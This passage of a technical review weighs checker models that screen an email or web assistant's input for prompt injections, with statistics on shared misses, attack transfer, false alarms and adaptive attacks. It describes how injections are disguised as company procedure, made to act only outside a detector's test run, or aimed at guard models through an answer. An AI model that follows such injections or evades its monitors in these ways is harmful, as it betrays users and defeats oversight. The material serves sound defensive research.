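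| Rule | Miss rate with independent errors | Miss rate with 10% co-failure | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One checker alone | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Any-flag | 0.8% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 13.0% | 0.7% |

The any-flag rule would miss ten attacks out of 100 instead of about one. That is half as many as one checker would miss, but the rule would raise almost three times as many false alarms. The majority rule's miss rate rises much less, because it would have missed most of the attacks that fool all three checkers anyway. The any-flag rule's advantage in miss rate over the majority rule shrinks from nearly ten percentage points to three, and its false alarm rate is still twenty times as high.

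More checkers of this kind wouldn't help. Ten of them would still miss 9.9% of attacks, and the any-flag rule would wrongly flag 40% of harmless emails.

It isn't clear whether 10% is a realistic figure for injections. Chen found that the co-failure rate depends strongly on how the question is asked. On 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one of the 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Options make it likely that at least one of many models will guess correctly.

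A checker that answers only "attack" or "harmless" can catch an attack by chance. A low co-failure rate could therefore come from a checker that often flags text at random, so co-failure rates for detectors mean little without their false positive rates.

### Overlap in tests with injections

Tests with real injections can show whether a checker misses the same attacks that hijack the working model. In the worst case, the checker would mainly catch attacks that the working model ignores anyway.

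*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports no sign of this for two detectors in production use. Of the attacks they missed, 39% to 44% succeeded against the target models, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. The detectors' misses therefore seem roughly independent of the attacks' success. This is better than the worst case, but it also means that the detectors weren't especially good at catching successful attacks, missing 53% to 68% of them.

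Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe++ tests compare how the same model acts on a page with how it classifies that page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in a separate detection test (section 2). In the other 26%, it had not flagged the page, so a second look by the same model would not have helped.

Individual models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. A separate check would have given Sonnet 5 many chances to stop an attack it was about to follow. But Sonnet 5 also flagged 21% of clean pages in the page format used for this comparison.

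A developer can also give the checker the same page in different formats. Chen and colleagues represented each web page in three text formats: its original HTML, the simpler markup language Markdown, and an accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers provide for screen readers. All three contained the complete injection, but the open model GPT-OSS 20B caught different attacks in different formats. It detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% in at least one of the three. For DeepSeek V3.1, checking all three formats added 9.4 percentage points.

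The format affected detection of some attacks more than others. On average, detection of attacks that try to change the assistant's role or preferences was 14 to 16 points lower in Markdown. For attacks that openly tell the assistant to ignore its previous instructions, the drop was 4 points.

Checking all formats catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. GPT-OSS wrongly flagged 30% of clean pages in HTML, 15% in Markdown and 35% as accessibility trees. Rejecting a page when any of its formats is flagged would therefore reject at least 35% of clean pages, and as many as 80% if the false alarms never overlapped.

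In another BrowseSafe++ experiment, a program revised injections separately for each of seven agents, trying up to 64 versions per task. It hijacked all seven on 284 of 1,024 tasks (28%), compared with about 12% expected if success on one agent were unrelated to success on the others. It hijacked Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on about 314 tasks, and on 90% of those it also hijacked all six of the others.

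This shows that the same tasks are risky for many agents, but not that one injection works on all of them, since the program could write a different text for each. In their work on jailbreaks, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against confusing the two. An attacker who faces several checkers at once needs a single email that gets past all of them.

### Injections that work on several models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues tested whether the same text works on different models.

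*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep the assistant's reply from revealing it. In one scenario, which is close to the running example, a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

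The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model often worked on other models too. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on a more vulnerable model rarely worked on resistant ones. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, for example, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

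Some attacks worked on many different models. One template, with only small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such attacks exploit something common in how developers train models to follow instructions. The transfer rates may be somewhat too high, though, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

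*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving six models the same 630 combinations of task and injection. The injections were meant to make an agent click a button or link. GPT-5 fell for 13% of them, and those attacks also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 43%, but those attacks worked on the other models only 39.1% of the time.

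Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers should develop their attacks on the most resistant model. But attacks transfer better from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 than the reverse partly because GPT-5 failed less often. The paper's percentages imply that about 71 attacks hijacked both models, which is 89% of GPT-5's roughly 80 failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's 271. Comparing each model's failure rates gives stronger evidence of shared weakness. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 89% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, compared with 43% of all attacks, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed on 90% of them, compared with 20% of all attacks.

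Injections aimed at AI reviewers of scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) refined hidden instructions against one model and tested them on others. Instructions refined against GPT-5 raised review scores by 2.2 points on GPT-5, 2.7 on DeepSeek and 2.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those refined against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15.

Attacks written for small models can fail entirely on large ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used automated searches to write injections for two open models with four billion parameters each. These injections did not transfer to GPT-5. When an attacker model refined its injections directly against GPT-5, about 5% succeeded.

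These results matter most for the methods in section 3 that compare behaviour, since comparing two model families reveals nothing if an injection hijacks both in the same way. Using a weaker model as a decoy is more promising, because an attack that works on a strong model usually works on a weaker one too. But attempts with attacks from Opus 4.5 still failed 19% to 56% of the time, depending on which other model they targeted, and none of those models was as small as the 1.5-billion-parameter decoy in little-canary.

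For checkers that give a verdict, the transfer of attacks between models is weaker evidence that the checkers miss the same attacks. The BrowseSafe++ results show that a model can recognise an injection that would hijack it, so an attack that hijacks two models won't necessarily get past both when they act as checkers.

### Choosing checkers that differ

Running the same model again gives the least variety. Chen compared repeated answers from the best single model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. Errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated runs and 0.42 between different models. Three runs of one model therefore give 1.2 effective votes, while three different models give 1.6. The mixed groups of three were also, on average, 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three runs of the best model.

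This advantage depended on the models being similarly accurate. When Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, on hard questions the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. Two weaker models can outvote a better one even if all three make different mistakes.

Choosing models from different families helps only modestly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation between two models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across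 families than within them.

The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks and their errors have correlation r, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of attacks and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of attacks. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 3.3%. Reducing each checker's miss rate to 7% instead lowers it to 2.8%. A developer may therefore gain more from a better checker than from one made by a different company. Gorbett and colleagues also found that individual pairs varied far more than the averages, with shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes sense to measure the specific pair being considered.

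Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together without using any test questions. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they have many patterns in common. The distance between answers x and y is:

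distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the compressed length, and xy is the two answers joined together. The researchers then shuffled the characters in each answer, repeated the calculation, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could explain. The remaining distance reflected how the models arranged their text, independently of its length and the characters in it.

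Model pairs with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks in the study, though the relationship was modest. Once the researchers had accounted for this distance, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers.

They then used the measure to choose diverse groups of five models and compared them with other groups of similar ability. Under a majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the others gave 12.7. The number of questions that all five models got wrong was only 0.39 per 100 lower for the diverse groups (95% interval 0.05 to 0.72). An any-flag system would benefit only from this smaller improvement.

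A developer could use the same method to choose checkers before collecting any attacks, since it needs only answers to ordinary questions. But all ten of Tieman and Markou's benchmarks consisted of such questions, so they did not test whether groups chosen this way also miss fewer injections.

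## What can a small test set show?

Many tests of cross-checking use only a few dozen or a few hundred attacks. One example is the test by Hossain and colleagues, whose guard and coordinator designs appear in section 2. They compiled 55 distinct attacks and used them in 400 runs on two older open models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B. Half of the runs had a defence switched on, and no attack succeeded in any of those:

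| Defence | Distinct attacks | Successes without the defence | Successes with the defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based filter | 25 | 30 of 100 runs | 0 of 100 runs |
| Coordinator | 15 | 10 of 50 runs | 0 of 50 runs |
| Chain with a guard | 15 | 15 of 50 runs | 0 of 50 runs |

Hossain and colleagues call this 100% mitigation. The results are also compatible with defences that miss a substantial share of attacks.

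### How much zero successes can rule out

Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding despite the defence. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a test without any successes would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a quick estimate, 3/n is close enough. The bound for Hossain and colleagues' test depends on what counts as an independent attempt:

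| What counts as one attempt | n | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every run with a defence | 200 | 1.5% |
| Every run with a model-based defence | 100 | 3.0% |
| Every distinct attack | 55 | 5.3% |
| Every distinct attack on the chain alone, or on the coordinator alone | 15 | 18.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to cross-checking, because half of the defended runs tested the rule-based filter, which uses no second model. A test needs 299 independent attempts without a success to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

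The usual formula for error bars, rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, because it gives error bars of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is unreliable for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

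They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both easy to compute. For zero successes in 55 attempts, these intervals extend to about 6.5%, slightly above the 5.3% in the table because they allow for error in both directions.

All of these methods assume that the attacks in the test are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Hossain and colleagues chose their attacks by hand, and an attacker who adapts to the defence would choose different ones.

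### Why repeated runs add little

Running the same attack again shows whether its result depends on the randomness in the model's output. A guard that detects a particular sentence once will probably detect it the next four times too, but those repeats don't show how the defence would handle a different attack.

The formula for the effective number of votes in section 5 also applies to repeated runs of one attack. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated runs on ordinary questions. At that correlation, five runs of an attack give as much information as 1.2 independent attempts, and at a correlation of 1 they give as much as a single attempt.

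Hossain and colleagues' runs may have been close to that extreme. Every count in the first table's last two columns is a multiple of five. This would happen if they had run 40 attacks five times each, with and without a defence, and each attack had worked either every time or never. The paper doesn't say this, and it lists 55 attacks, not 40, but 50 runs can't be divided equally among 15 attacks either.

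The breakdown by type of attack fits the same pattern. It lists 380 cases and gives each type's success rate with no defence, from 100% for requests to delegate the job to another agent down to 0% for three types. Multiplying each type's number of cases by its success rate and adding the results gives 110 successes, twice the 55 in the main results.

The two tables may not conflict. If half of the 380 cases were runs with a defence, the number of successes would be exactly 55, and the number for each type would again be a multiple of five. This still leaves 20 of the 400 runs unaccounted for. The breakdown also lists ten types of attack, whereas the text describes eight.

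Bowyer and colleagues examined a similar problem, in which a test asks several questions about each passage of text. If some passages are harder than others, the answers to questions about the same passage are correlated. An established correction to the usual error bars for such groups also failed in their small simulated tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every size they tried. When a test has zero successes, a simple and cautious alternative is to count each distinct attack once. By that count, Watts and Sokol's extrapolation (section 4) rests on a single attack.

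### Attacks that fail without a defence

An attack that the working model ignores can't show whether the defence works. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the attack failed in 145 of the 200 undefended runs. Three types of attack, including direct orders to override the instructions, had a success rate of 0%, so a defence that did nothing would also have scored perfectly on them. These three types make up 150 of the 380 cases in the breakdown.

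The more useful question is how many of the attacks that work without a defence still work with it. If the pattern of fives does reflect repeated runs, only 11 distinct attacks worked without a defence: six in the filter's test, three in the chain's and two in the coordinator's. The upper bounds on the share of such attacks that get through are then much higher:

| Defence | Attacks that worked without it | Upper bound on the share that get through |
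|---|---:|---:|
| All three defences together | 11 | 24% |
| Chain and coordinator together | 5 | 45% |
| Chain | 3 | 63% |
| Coordinator | 2 | 78% |

Only ten undefended runs succeeded in the coordinator's test, so the bound for the coordinator would be 26% even if each of those runs came from a different attack.

Small test sets will become a bigger problem as working models improve. If a working model already resists 99% of the 1,000 attacks in a test, only the ten or so that succeed can show whether a checker helps. A tester can reduce the problem by first finding attacks that succeed without the checker and then testing the checker on those.

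### What the test could not separate

Hossain and colleagues built the rule-based filter from patterns in their own attack list, so it could score perfectly on that list by matching known phrases. The test therefore doesn't show that a second model was necessary (section 2). The researchers conclude that comprehensive detection mattered more than a sophisticated design.

Because all three defences scored zero, the test also can't rank them. A harder set of attacks might have revealed a difference, but only if each defence faced the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues describe the workloads as identical but list a separate set of attacks for each defence.

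The tests may also have used different working models. Hossain and colleagues' abstract reports that, without a defense, 30% of attacks succeeded against ChatGLM and 20% against Llama 2. Those rates match the main results exactly if the coordinator's test used only Llama 2 and the other two tests used only ChatGLM.

The paper also reports that the defences preserved full functionality for harmless queries, but it doesn't give a false positive rate or the number of harmless queries tested. A coordinator that refused every request would have produced the same zeros. In the example of the supplier's email, the results therefore can't show whether the user would ever receive a summary.

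The same bound applies to false positives. Hermes Labs found none in 40 ordinary prompts with its little-canary tool (section 3), which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 7.2%.

### Comparing two checkers on the same prompts

If two checkers read the same attacks, a tester can compare their verdicts one attack at a time. Suppose that checker A misses 20 of 100 attacks and checker B misses 12. Those totals can come from quite different results:

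| Attacks missed by | First case | Second case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both checkers | 11 | 6 |
| Only A | 9 | 14 |
| Only B | 1 | 6 |
| Neither | 79 | 74 |

Only the attacks on which the checkers disagree can show which one is better. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. In the first case, B wins nine of the ten disagreements. Ten coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven only 2% of the time, so B is probably better. In the second case, B wins 14 of 20, and 20 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven 12% of the time.

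A tester with only the totals would have to treat them as results from two separate sets of 100 attacks. A difference of at least eight misses would then occur by chance about 18% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues explain that a paired comparison is more precise when the two models tend to do well and badly on the same questions, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Language models usually do, as section 5 describes. This correlation makes a second checker less useful as a backup, but it also makes it easier to tell which of two checkers is better.

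Bowyer and colleagues also give a way to calculate intervals for F1 scores, since ordinary error bars don't apply to F1, which isn't a simple average. For GPT-5.1's errors at a threshold of 0.5 in Le and colleagues' test (section 4), this method gives an F1 interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.90.

The much smaller gain of 0.016 from adding a second judge could still be real, since the judges received the same prompts, but checking this would require the verdicts on individual prompts.

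### When attacks are rare

A checker's precision depends on how common attacks are, as the example in section 1 showed. If b is the share of inputs that are attacks, then:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

Suppose a checker has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and the checker catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. Precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%, so roughly eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

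Better recall hardly changes this. A checker that caught every attack would have a precision of 9%. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. A test would need more than 3,300 independent harmless inputs to show that the rate was that low, even if none of them raised a false alarm.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examined this problem for systems that look for intruders in computer logs. In its example, a small site produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

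Axelsson was mainly concerned with the person who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. An assistant can block an email without asking anyone, so lower precision is acceptable if a false alarm does little harm. But if the assistant regularly refuses to summarise real supplier emails, its user may start opening them without it or switch the checker off.

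The actual share of attacks is hard to determine. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the public archive Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages after checking the matches, about one in 124,000. At that rate, the checker in the example would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms for each injection it caught.

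This is a minimum, because the search could only find injections that contained one of the phrases. Many of the injections were attempts by website owners to stop programs from copying their content, which may not harm users. The rate for business email could be quite different, since an attacker can choose whom to write to.

### A test with 47,611 examples

Larger tests can measure the low false positive rates that matter when attacks are rare. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested four detectors on 41,981 attacks and 5,630 harmless texts. Two were versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The others were Jev, a commercial model designed to give reliable probabilities, and GPT-5.5 prompted to act as a judge.

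All four give each text a score. The first column of results shows how many attacks each detector caught when the alarm threshold was high enough to flag only 1% of harmless texts:

| Detector | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Attacks caught at the 0.5 threshold | Harmless texts flagged at the 0.5 threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% |
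| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.3% |

At a 1% false positive rate, even the best detector missed seven out of eight attacks. If one input in a thousand were an attack, only about 1% of the inputs Jev flagged would be attacks. At the 0.5 threshold, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged harmless texts more often than attacks.

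GPT-5.5 was the best detector by a common measure, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. This was 0.897 for GPT-5.5 and 0.871 for Jev. But Jev caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector can rank texts well overall and still give some harmless ones very high scores, and when the false positive rate must be low, those texts determine the threshold.

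*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that ranking measures can be a poor guide to how useful a detector is at low false positive rates. The best detector changed with the test set. Fine-tuned language models were usually strongest, but a simple method based on word frequencies remained competitive when the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

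### What more examples do not fix

Lan and colleagues' results depend heavily on where the examples came from:

| Source | Attacks | Harmless texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| BIPIA | 36,075 | 53 |
| PIDS-Bench | 5,380 | 5,488 |
| Tensor Trust | 526 | 0 |
| NotInject | 0 | 89 |

BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, supplied 86% of the attacks, so the overall figures mostly measure performance on BIPIA. A detector that missed every BIPIA attack but caught all the others would have scored 14%, higher than any of the four detectors scored at the 1% false positive rate. Adding another 36,000 attacks from BIPIA would make the figures more precise but no more representative.

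Nearly all of the harmless texts also came from a single source, *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which includes many harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as explanations of security problems. At a 1% false positive rate, only 56 of the 5,630 harmless texts can score above the threshold, so a fairly small number of difficult prompts could have raised the threshold. Detection might be better on ordinary email, where fewer harmless texts look like attacks.

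The examples are also not fully independent. Shire and Kim used a language model to paraphrase every harmless prompt in their main collection, and 2,693 of their 43,172 entries reuse text from other entries. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may make examples dependent and give no confidence intervals.

Real attacks also repeat each other. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections in Common Crawl and two other sources combined, but 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. A filter for those templates would do very well on a random sample of these injections, however large, but might miss all injections that don't use them.

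### Detectors that learn the test set

A detector can also score well by learning what the examples in a collection look like. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections of attacks and harmless texts, about 105,000 examples in total. Eleven contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector could label their texts correctly by recognising which collection each came from. A classifier trained to identify a text's collection was right 96.6% of the time.

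Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When the training and test examples came from the same collections, the ranking measure was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when he left out one collection at a time during training and tested the probe on that collection. He tried seven established methods for reducing such gaps, and none closed it.

The effect on ordinary email was large. One of the harmless collections consists of emails from Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others, while a probe trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%. A developer who tested only the first probe would expect about one false alarm in 125 emails, but at another company the rate might be closer to one in six.

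A language model used as a judge needs no such training, but its results depend on its prompt. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four prompts. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the prompt that caught the most injections, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. A test with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the model in general.

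Shire and Kim found a similar problem with classifiers they had trained. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on examples like those in its training data, but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold gave any of their three types of classifier both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the difficult harmless prompts.

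They then added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. This removed nearly all false alarms on prompts they had written in the same style, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. If they had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have seemed solved.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested directly whether detectors react to individual words. They used 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, and then removed those words:

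| Detector | Flagged with the words | Flagged without the words |
|---|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms on these prompts and nearly all of Prompt Guard 2's, but hardly any of Deepset's. Li and colleagues also report that Lakera Guard flagged only 9.1% of a larger set of ordinary prompts, 49 percentage points below its rate on these prompts. They attribute the difference to the trigger words, but removing the words lowered Lakera Guard's rate by only 11 points, so most of the difference must come from something else about the prompts.

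The position of a text in the prompt can also affect the result. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave them to models trained to resist injections. A version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. In the training data, the attack usually comes after a harmless text, and the model seems to have learned to treat whatever comes second as an attack.

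Such shortcuts cause misses as well as false alarms. A detector that relies on typical attack phrases may overlook the line in the supplier's email that asks for a telephone number in ordinary business language. It may also flag a harmless newsletter that quotes an attack to warn about it. Of the 27,860 phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, 15,785 were not injections. The phrases also occur in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

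### What a small test can establish

A small test can show that a design works at all. Suppose an attack succeeds in all five runs without a checker and in none of five runs with it. If the checker made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Repeating the same attack is useful here because the question is about that particular attack. Hossain and colleagues showed this for three attacks with the chain and two with the coordinator, if the pattern in their results has been read correctly. If so, both designs can stop some attacks that would otherwise work on these older models.

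One successful attack is enough to show that a specific flaw exists. In 2022, Buono's single added sentence (section 1) disproved the idea that a second prompt would always catch the attack. One success can't show how often the flaw matters, but a developer can repeat the attack to confirm the flaw, then vary the wording to find its cause.

A false alarm can be just as informative. If a checker blocks the supplier's genuine announcement of a new contact person, the developer can remove one sentence at a time until the checker allows the message.

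Small tests can also reveal large effects, especially when they compare matched versions of the same text. Li and colleagues had only 113 prompts, but removing the trigger words reduced the number that ProtectAI flagged from 61 to 27. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large. The number that Deepset flagged fell by only one, which could easily be chance.

A developer could test a checker for the email assistant in the same way, by taking 50 real supplier emails and adding a different hidden instruction to a copy of each. If the checker caught 45 of the 50 altered copies, the Wilson interval for its recall on attacks of this kind would run from 79% to 96%. This result would distinguish the checker from one that catches half of such attacks, but not from one that catches 95%. If it flagged none of the 50 originals, its false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

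## What happens when attackers adapt to the check?

Willison (2022) argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that using more language models to detect prompt injection is fundamentally flawed. In his view, a defence that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will look for and find the other 1%. They also copy each other, since anyone who can write English can adapt someone else's injection.

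Willison compared this with SQL injection (section 1). When a SQL injection attack succeeds, the programmer can find the mistake and apply a fix that reliably works, but when a developer patches an AI detector with more AI, nobody can verify that the patch has removed the vulnerability.

Suppose a checker misses 1% of an attacker's attempts, and the working model obeys everything the checker lets through. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

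P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the checker, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. An attacker who sends near-copies of one text would do worse, because the checker would probably catch them all for the same reason. An attacker who learns from each failure could do much better.

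Willison also expected false alarms. Early web forums often removed anything that looked like an HTML tag, which made them useless for discussing HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate a blog post about prompt injection.

He allowed that a defence that works 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications, and that it may not matter if a user tricks a chatbot into giving that user a strange answer. He suggested asking a person to approve dangerous actions, and he thought there might be systems that nobody should build until a robust solution exists.

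The argument shows why a checker can't guarantee that it will catch every attack, but not how much work it takes to find one it misses. A checker that raised the number of attempts an attacker needs from ten to ten million would be very useful even without a guarantee.

### How attacks get past a checker

The most direct way for attackers to adapt is to address the checker in the injected text, as in the 2022 example that Willison reproduced (section 1). The injected text can in principle steer any model that reads it. But text addressed to a checker is unusual in an email, so it also gives the checker something to detect.

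An attacker can evade the check by making the injection look like ordinary business. The attacker presents their goal as something the assistant's task requires, such as a step in a company procedure, instead of ordering the assistant to abandon the task. A checker without information about the company's procedures can't tell a false one from a real one. If it flagged every email that mentioned a procedure, it would block a lot of legitimate email.

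Methods that compare behaviour, such as MELON and known-answer detection (section 3), have a different weakness. They test the text under conditions that necessarily differ from the real task. An attacker can exploit that difference with an instruction that makes the model behave normally in the test but follow the injection in the real task. DataFlip (section 3) attacks known-answer detection in this way.

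A checker that reads only the working model's answer is harder for attackers to reach, but they can still attack it through that answer. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with jailbreaks on systems where a guard model reviews each answer. The method finds a string that misleads the guard when it appears at the start of an answer, then gets the working model to begin its answer with that string. It worked on several guards, including ones based on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, even in a setting where the attacker had no access to the guard.

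Those models are now several generations old, so we can't infer much from the result about how often the method would work today. But the route the method used still exists in any system where one model reads another's output. In the chains described in section 2, for example, the supplier's email could influence the guard through the summary, even though the guard never reads the email.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

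*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, reports a systematic attempt to break twelve published defences. Its 14 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Six of the defences are checkers: DataSentinel, MELON and four filters that classify text as safe or unsafe (Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard). The other six change the working model's prompt or training, and two of those mainly target jailbreaks.

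The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each repeatedly proposes texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising texts and revises them.

| Attacker | How the attack improves | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based program | It calculates which words to change from the model's internal values | The inside of the model |
| Reinforcement learning | A model revises its text over five rounds, and training reinforces what worked | The system's outputs and a score for each attempt |
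| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new versions based on earlier ones, up to 800 attempts per scenario | The system's outputs and, for filters, the verdict and confidence score |
| People | More than 500 contestants revise their texts by hand, for $20,000 in prizes | The agent's reasoning and tool calls |

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They found the gradient-based program unreliable and used it on only one defence, which was designed to stop jailbreaks. They also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if someone can beat it by running a cluster of graphics cards for a day.

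This table shows the results of the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the agent benchmark described in section 2. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template. The median number of attempts covers only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
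|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

With Gemini as the working model, the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the four filters. It succeeded in 71% against PIGuard, but PIGuard nearly halved the number of tasks the assistant completed. The researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep this resistance if someone tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate.

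Testing with only a fixed attack can be misleading, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. The template never worked on this model, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The rate was the same with PromptGuard. The higher figure for Protect AI isn't directly comparable, because the researchers left out some attack goals that the filter made impossible by removing the data the attacker wanted.

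Many of the successful texts showed no obvious hostile intent. One presented deleting a file as part of a company's policy on rescheduling meetings. The researchers conclude that filters can't catch such texts, especially out of context, without flagging many more harmless ones.

The search had an advantage over most real attackers because it received each filter's confidence score. A score that falls from 0.99 to 0.90 shows that a change helped, even if the filter still blocks the text. An attacker who emails a company normally gets much less feedback.

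Keeping a defence secret helps little if attackers can keep trying, as the attack on MELON shows. With Llama 3.3 70B as the working model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON. By chance, it found texts that triggered the harmful tool call only in the run that contained the user's request. When the researchers added a full description of MELON to the search, it soon produced instructions that applied only outside the test run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

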